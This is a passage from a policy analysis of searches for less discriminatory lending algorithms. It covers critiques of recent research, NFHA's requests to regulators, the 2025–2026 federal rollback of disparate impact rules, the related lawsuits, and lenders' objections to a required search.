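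There is good evidence that this happens. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* identified people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. Some were approved by one lender and denied by another, so a denial doesn't depend only on the borrower. Among those who got a loan and didn't default, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than White applicants to have had all their applications approved. Under the two papers' assumption, many of those denials would count as correct.

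This is an odd position for Akinwumi, who argued in 2021 that lending data reflect past discrimination. Samad and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires accurate data in credit reports, but a lender can make a bad decision using accurate data.

The value of the loans has problems of its own. The paper starts from this formula:

expected value = P × R − (1 − P) × L

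P is the chance of repayment, R is the amount repaid and L is the amount lost in a default. Samad and colleagues use the model's accuracy for P and drop the loss term, saying that their assumptions allow it. Ignoring interest, a model with 67% accuracy then scores $670 million on $1 billion of loans. With losses counted, it scores $670 million − $330 million = $340 million. Counting losses doesn't change the order of the models, but it raises the value of each percentage point of accuracy from $10 million to $20 million. The chart therefore halves the apparent cost of choosing a less accurate model.

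Neither figure is a profit. A lender that lends $1 billion and gets back $670 million has lost $330 million before interest. Real mortgages perform far better. In the loan records behind *Measuring Fairness*, 2.9% of borrowers fell 90 days behind within two years. Because each model lends the same $1 billion, the vertical axis measures only accuracy, expressed in dollars. It doesn't show how many people get loans or who they are, which is what financial inclusion usually means.

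### The models that used race

According to the poster, including race increased expected loan value and reduced denials of Black applicants. Even if that is right, scoring applicants by race is disparate treatment, so Lee and Floridi left it out of their main models. Five of the ten points on the chart, including the one with the lowest denial rate, are therefore not realistic options.

The benefit may not be stable either, since adding race tended to raise denials of Black applicants slightly in the 2011 data. Naive Bayes denied Black applicants at a rate 10.7 percentage points higher than random forest did in 2011, but it was the more lenient of the two in 2021. Samad and colleagues say their results show that the method is robust. It worked on both datasets but gave different answers, so a lender would have to run the comparison on its own data.

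Samad and colleagues also base part of their case for including race on a misreading of one chart. It plots the change in each model's accuracy once the model can use race, and they describe CART's gains as potential improvements in fairness, but a model can become more accurate at predicting past denials without becoming fairer.

A model that excludes race can still use variables that correlate with it. Lee and Floridi calculated that, for an otherwise typical applicant in their sample, the probability of being Black was 36% with a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration and 19% without one. Loan type also helped predict denial. They found that the choice of model mattered more than whether it included race, which is the best support for a horizontal search in either paper.

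Samad and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that a single lender, uniform loan terms and all-or-nothing repayment may not capture real lending, and they call their findings a foundation for further work. A lender could fix much of the design by using its own repayment records, calculating the AIR, and counting profits and losses.

### Searching within one type of model

A horizontal search can turn up a better model, but it can't show that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, built a vertical search that can do both for linear models. It looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups, subject to two limits:

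- It must not deny a larger share of the applicants who would repay than the current model does.
- It must not approve a larger share of those who would default.

The two limits protect a lender better than a single limit on accuracy, because two models can make the same number of mistakes and cost the lender different amounts. Suppose two models each make 20 mistakes, and a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns. If the first model rejects 15 good borrowers and approves 5 bad ones, it costs the lender 15 + 15 = 30 times what a good loan earns. If the second rejects 5 good borrowers and approves 15 bad ones, it costs 5 + 45 = 50 times that amount.

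The software tracks the gap of the best model found so far and the smallest gap that any linear model could achieve. The search ends when the two are equal. If the resulting model is no better than the lender's current one, this proves that no linear LDA exists for that dataset and those measures. The proof doesn't cover other types of model or additional variables.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of starting model and three lending scenarios. They found a model with a smaller gap in each one. In one audit, the gap in wrongful denials between people with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. On new data, the gap still narrowed in 15 of the 18 audits.

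The limits on performance held up much less well on new data. By the published figures, only about three of the 18 alternatives stayed within both limits, even with the small allowance Gillis and colleagues gave some of them. In one audit of German credit data, the original model approved 34% of applicants who would default, and the alternative approved 62%. That dataset has only 1,000 people, and a lender with millions of records should do better. Still, most of these models would not count as LDAs if the lender had to meet the same business need on new applicants.

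### Does a fairer model almost always exist?

Samad and colleagues write that "there is almost always a less discriminatory algorithm should one look for it". Laufer and colleagues provide the best theoretical support for this. If two groups each have 500 applicants, and 450 in the first and 400 in the second would repay, a perfect model approves those 850 people and leaves a gap between the groups' approval rates. Closing this gap with the smallest loss means turning away 50 applicants from the first group who would repay, which still leaves 800 of the 850, or 94%.

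One way to score a model is to subtract the share of bad applicants it approves from the share of good applicants it approves. The model with no gap scores 0.94. A more realistic model that approves 80% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones scores 0.50, which leaves plenty of room for a model that is fairer and scores higher. However, the proof assumes perfect knowledge of who will repay. It shows that a fairer set of decisions exists, but a lender may not be able to find it from the information on an application.

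Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But they show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close, so they don't think the difficulty excuses a lender from looking.

The gains vary a lot in practice. Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random samples of the data and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. On an income dataset, this cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees but by less than one point for random forests. On the German credit data, it made no statistically reliable difference. Hays and colleagues found that choosing the least disparate model usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest exception was random forests trained on HMDA data, where accuracy could fall by about 5%.

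The claim is therefore close to true if "less discriminatory" means any improvement at all and the current model makes a fair number of mistakes. The evidence doesn't show that a lender will almost always find an improvement that is large enough to matter, involves no trade-off, and lasts on new applicants.

### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Black and colleagues propose a duty to search among equally accurate models. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, leave open whether a lender should accept some loss of performance. Their software leaves the user to decide how much loss to allow.

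Upstart and its independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, reached an impasse over that choice. The monitor, which published its final report in 2024, accepted a difference within the margin of uncertainty. Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.800, give or take 0.005, and the alternative has 0.797. On the monitor's approach, the data don't show that the alternative is worse. Upstart could reply that 0.797 is still the best estimate, and that it would bear the cost on every loan.

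Both positions are reasonable, but the margin of uncertainty is an awkward threshold because it depends on how much data the lender has. With four times as many loans, the margin would shrink by about half, to 0.0025, and the same alternative would fail. A lender with little data would have to accept a larger possible loss than one with a lot.

A limit in dollars would be easier to defend. If an alternative model raised defaults from 3.0% to 3.1% of a $1 billion portfolio, the lender would lose up to $1 million more in principal. It could weigh that loss against the number of additional Black borrowers approved. This requires repayment data, which a lender has but the 2025 paper lacked.

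Upstart now promotes its own method of searching for LDAs. In *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, the company describes using adversarial training and says it believes this improves fairness while upholding its commitment to accurate risk assessment.

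## What NFHA asked regulators to require, and how federal policy changed

A lender that voluntarily searches for an LDA decides how hard to look and how much accuracy to give up. Akinwumi and colleagues wanted federal regulators to make part of that decision. Their 2021 Brookings paper details the requests, and NFHA still cites it in its filings.

### What the 2021 paper asked for

NFHA's main request was that examiners search for LDAs themselves when they inspect a lender, and explain their method in advance. A lender that knew the method could run the same search and fix its model before the inspection. NFHA also wanted regulators to tell lenders to treat a rigorous search as a normal part of compliance, and to remind them that examiners look favourably on firms that find and correct their own violations. In 2021 the agencies had not updated their fair lending examination procedures for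 several years, and many lenders using machine learning didn't know which measures examiners would apply.

Banks could include this work in their existing checks for "model risk", the harm a bad model can do to the bank through losses, poor decisions or a damaged reputation. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk in 2011. Akinwumi and colleagues asked the agencies to add discrimination against consumers to the definition. Banks were already supposed to check that their training data represented their market, because unrepresentative data can lose them money. Under the wider definition, they would also check that it represented protected groups. One way to improve the data would be to add records from minority-owned banks and community development lenders, many of which struggle to meet the credit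 bureaus' minimum reporting requirements.

The paper called for the same tests on scores and models that lenders buy from other companies. This is difficult to carry out. Black and colleagues note in their 2026 interview study that fair lending law covers the lender but not the vendor of a credit score. The lender can measure a purchased score's effect on each group, but it usually can't retrain the model behind it.

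Some lenders also screen people before they count as applicants, using models that supposedly detect fraud. According to Akinwumi and colleagues, a few of these models define "fraud" as a likelihood of not repaying, which is credit risk. The lender then leaves the rejected people out of its fairness tests. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply, and the screen removes 300 of the Black applicants and 100 of the White ones. The lender approves 490 of the 700 remaining Black applicants and 720 of the 900 White ones. Its test gives an AIR of 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.88, but among everyone who applied the ratio is 0.49 ÷ 0.72 = 0.68. Akinwumi and colleagues asked regulators to apply the same fair lending checks to any model that screens people out.

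The last major request was for data. Akinwumi and colleagues asked the agencies to add records to the federal National Survey of Mortgage Originations, which had only about 30,000, and to include credit scores in the public HMDA records. They also suggested in the 2021 paper that the CFPB require all lenders to collect applicants' race and sex, as mortgage lenders do. The shortage of public data later limited both of Akinwumi's experiments.

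Akinwumi returned to the legal obstacles in "AI Governance: Overcoming Policy Barriers to Fairness and Privacy", a May 2025 essay for the *Connecticut Law Review*. According to the abstract on the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Research* page, he examines how ECOA and the Fair Housing Act affect the use of protected-class data, identifies policy gaps that hold back fairness techniques, and recommends combining technical safeguards with strong oversight. In an LDA search, a lender needs protected-class data to compare models' effects on each group.

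### An expectation without a standard

Before 2025 the CFPB accepted the general principle that lenders should look for less discriminatory models. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in Consumer Lending* describes CFPB guidance stressing that creditors using machine learning need to find less discriminatory alternatives and keep testing their models. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that regulators expected the firm to search for alternatives and document its searches.

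Lenders didn't know what would satisfy that expectation. Another lawyer complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on how to measure disparity, and a vendor said regulators had not fully approved many of the newer debiasing methods. In 2024, the Consumer Federation of America was still asking the Bureau to clarify that lenders had a duty to search. The American Banker opinion article *CFPB should encourage the use of AI to reduce lending discrimination* urged regulators to explicitly endorse AI-assisted searches.

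The history of BISG, a method for estimating race from surname and address, suggests that clearer guidance would have changed lenders' behaviour. Lenders were nervous about demographic data, but after the CFPB published a paper on the method, many adopted it as the industry standard. One vendor called it imperfect but something "we can all coalesce around".

Without similar guidance on searches, lenders set their own rules. One institution compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and treated the model as low-risk if it didn't widen the historical gap. A lender using that test could skip the search. It would also be accepting past default rates without question, which Akinwumi warned against in his 2021 argument about steering.

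Many lenders also separated the people who built models from the people who tested them for bias. They did this to keep race out of the models, but it made searching slow. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis showing what was wrong with it. An LDA search depends on repeated comparisons, but another firm limited how often its developers could run its automatic bias estimator because repeated runs might indirectly reveal applicants' demographics.

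### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) listed the main federal changes in its 14 August letter to Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. The changes involve the CFPB, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

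| Date | Agency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CFPB | Withdrew a 2022 circular on explaining credit denials made with complex algorithms |
| January 2026 | HUD | Proposed removing disparate impact from its Fair Housing Act regulations |
| February 2026 | FHFA | Repealed its regulation on fair lending and equitable housing finance plans |
| April 2026 | HUD | Withdrew guidance on digital advertising of housing and credit |
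| April 2026 | CFPB | Removed disparate impact from Regulation B |
| July 2026 | FTC | Proposed a policy statement that would override state anti-bias rules for AI |
| August 2026 | FTC | Announced that it would stop pursuing disparate impact under ECOA |

NFHA still described HUD's change as a proposal in August. The CFPB's change to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July, matters most for LDA searches. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) explains that the Bureau deleted the "effects test", Regulation B's wording on disparate impact. Examiners who follow the new rule have no disparate impact violations to look for under ECOA, so they have no reason to ask whether a lender searched for a less discriminatory alternative.

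The FTC's July proposal concerns state law. Its title refers to the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, and the agency relies on its power to police deceptive practices. NFHA replied that the FTC had not made the factual or legal case for deception, and that state fair lending laws had existed alongside the FTC Act for decades. The dispute depends on the same factual question as the LDA research, which is whether a lender can find a fairer model that predicts default equally well. If it can, choosing that model doesn't suppress accuracy.

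### The argument over ECOA's wording

The CFPB's legal reason for its rule was that ECOA lacks phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The Bureau also argued that disparate impact liability is bad policy and constitutionally suspect because it leads creditors to disadvantage some people based on their protected characteristics.

NFHA and its allies responded in December 2025 with *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule*. They focus on ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and argue that this phrase covers effects. By analogy, they say that someone who separates a banana from an orange by shape also separates them on the basis of colour, even without meaning to. The analogy isn't very convincing, because most people would say that the person sorted the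 fruit by shape and that the colours happened to differ.

The historical argument is better. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* three years before Congress passed ECOA. Congress also used a different word, "because", in ECOA's protections for people who receive public assistance or exercise their consumer rights. An early draft of the bill defined discrimination as an "invidious distinction", but the subcommittee deleted the definition after officials from the FTC and the Federal Reserve warned that courts might take "invidious" to require intent.

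Other parts of NFHA's case are more ambiguous. In the Americans with Disabilities Act, Congress defined discrimination "on the basis of disability" to include standards with a discriminatory effect. This shows that the phrase can cover effects, but also that Congress knew how to say so explicitly. Under ECOA, courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can also break ECOA's rules on denial notices by accident, so the provision doesn't have to refer to disparate impact. NFHA's best reply is that some House members objected to this limit on punitive damages because it would prevent full recovery in disparate impact cases, so they evidently assumed that such cases existed.

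NFHA says that disparate impact analysis doesn't require a lender to disadvantage anyone, and that the CFPB couldn't produce one concrete example of the harm it feared. Whether the Bureau's worry is justified depends on how a lender searches for a less discriminatory model. A lender that drops an unnecessary variable still applies the same formula to everyone. Distribution matching, which uses borrowers' race in training, is closer to what the Bureau fears, and it can lead to denials for some control-group applicants who would otherwise have been approved.

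### The lawsuits

NFHA sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. In its announcement, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) said the rule would let lenders use models that unnecessarily exclude creditworthy people "without any requirement to implement fairer alternatives". The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, an advocacy group, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test models for discrimination. One of the firms representing them is Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart.

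Besides their argument about ECOA's meaning, the plaintiffs say the CFPB made its decision arbitrarily and broke the rules for making regulations. NFHA objects that the Bureau allowed only 30 days for comments, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and then made no material changes. Akinwumi's Responsible AI Lab used four large language models to classify more than 64,500 comments and found that 96% of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. That shows strong opposition among commenters, but an agency doesn't have to follow the majority of them, and the number of opponents doesn't determine what ECOA means.

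The plaintiffs must also show that the rule harmed them. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says that organisations must prove a rule directly interfered with their core activities, and that such cases most often fail on this point. NFHA alleges that its work on reducing disparate impact risk will halt because creditors will stop engaging with it. BLDS and SolasAI may find it easier to show harm, since they could lose paying customers.

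Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the plaintiffs didn't ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while she considers the case. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so she is unlikely to rule before then. The publication expects the losing side to appeal, and thinks the Supreme Court will probably have the final word and that the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. By suing, NFHA therefore risks a national ruling against disparate impact under ECOA, which would be much harder to reverse than a regulation.

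*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs also challenge the changes to Regulation B, so two courts could reach different conclusions about the same rule.

### Lenders' objections to a required search

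Lenders mostly worry about losing accuracy. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that some developers would accept no loss at all, and one vendor said they would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. NFHA replies that an LDA, by definition, meets the lender's legitimate needs. Its general counsel has also said that the disparate impact framework helped lenders "drive profitability", though NFHA's announcement includes no supporting figures. A lawyer at one bank similarly didn't think regulators expected the bank to make unprofitable decisions.

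Many lenders are less strict about accuracy once a model is in use. A model usually gets worse as the economy and applicants change, and one vendor described firms that let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain. Some measure performance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who don't. If a lender's model starts with a KS of 0.50 and the lender allows a 2.5% decline, the KS can fall to 0.4875. The lender would keep using that model at 0.49, yet it might reject a fairer model for starting at 0.49. The lender could answer that the fairer model would also get worse over time, and from a lower starting point. It is reasonable to weigh that difference, but it hardly justifies rejecting every fairer model that starts out less accurate.

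Lenders also object to uncertainty. Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to set an acceptable loss of performance, and an engineer said that "a number" would make the job easier. Their comments support the 2021 request for examiners to publish their measures and methods. The 2021 paper doesn't propose a number. If regulators set a fixed one, a lender might do only enough to meet it, and a loss of performance that is trivial for one loan product could be expensive for another.

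The hardest objection is that the search for less discriminatory models has no stopping point, and NFHA's demand for the "least" discriminatory model makes this worse. The 2021 proposal implies a partial answer. If examiners disclosed how they search, a lender that searched just as thoroughly and found nothing better could reasonably stop. But this depends on examiners doing the searches, and they now have much less reason to.

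### What still binds a lender

The CFPB can change its regulation but not ECOA itself. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently found disparate impact claims available under ECOA, and the new rule doesn't settle whether those courts were right. Applicants can still sue, but ECOA protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A credit card or car lender that now stops searching for less discriminatory models may therefore face little risk of damages for what it does while the rule stands.

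Mortgage lenders have less protection. Even if HUD deletes its regulation, it can't undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have a separate statutory duty not to discriminate, although the National Fair Housing Alliance says that FHFA has rescinded the orders and bulletins that explained how to comply. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that FHFA give the two companies written directions. FHFA neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in August 2026.

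State law may prove more important. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, say that their civil rights laws still prohibit unjustified disparate impacts, including in lending. They describe such an impact as unnecessary harm done "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available", which is close to the definition of an LDA. The FTC's attempt to override state rules matters so much because a national lender would otherwise have to use one model that satisfies these states or build separate models.

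Private groups can bring cases too, but underwriting models are difficult to challenge. NFHA points to its 2019 settlement with Facebook over housing advertisements and a 2026 settlement with a tenant-screening company that restricted access for people with housing vouchers. In both cases, outsiders could observe at least part of the problem by using the service, but they can't observe a lender's unused candidate models that way. NFHA also says the administration keeps trying to cut federal funding for the local organisations that investigate discrimination.

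In the August letter, NFHA therefore asked Congress for measures that depend less on a single regulator. It wants independent audits before and after a lender starts using a model, lists of the variables each model uses, and legal responsibility for vendors as well as lenders. It also asked Congress not to give any one agency exclusive control over AI in housing and finance. The variable lists would be easy to produce and might expose an obvious proxy, but they wouldn't show whether a fairer model existed.

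### Would lenders search without supervision?

The 2026 interviews suggest that many lenders would not search for less discriminatory models without legal pressure. A lawyer at one institution said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and a vendor said that nobody did the work out of kindness. Executives could overrule the fair lending team and keep the original model if they decided an alternative wasn't worth the cost. Another lawyer warned that testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk, presumably because a record of an uncorrected disparity would help a plaintiff.

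People whose jobs depend on fair lending rules may exaggerate how much those rules matter. Black and colleagues also found many of their participants through professional contacts, after approaching more than 100 people. One engineer's account of what lenders didn't test is more persuasive evidence of the rules' influence. ECOA prohibits discrimination on grounds including religion, age and marital status, but the engineer said firms mainly tested for race and sex and weren't interested in developing tests for other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied. If that account is typical, lenders were guided more by what examiners checked than by what the statute covered.

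The interviews took place before the CFPB's final rule, so they don't cover what lenders have done since July 2026. Large banks have the staff and software to keep searching for less discriminatory models, and the models they use may still be in use after the current administration ends. Smaller lenders that only ever dropped one variable at a time have put less work into the search and could stop without telling anyone.
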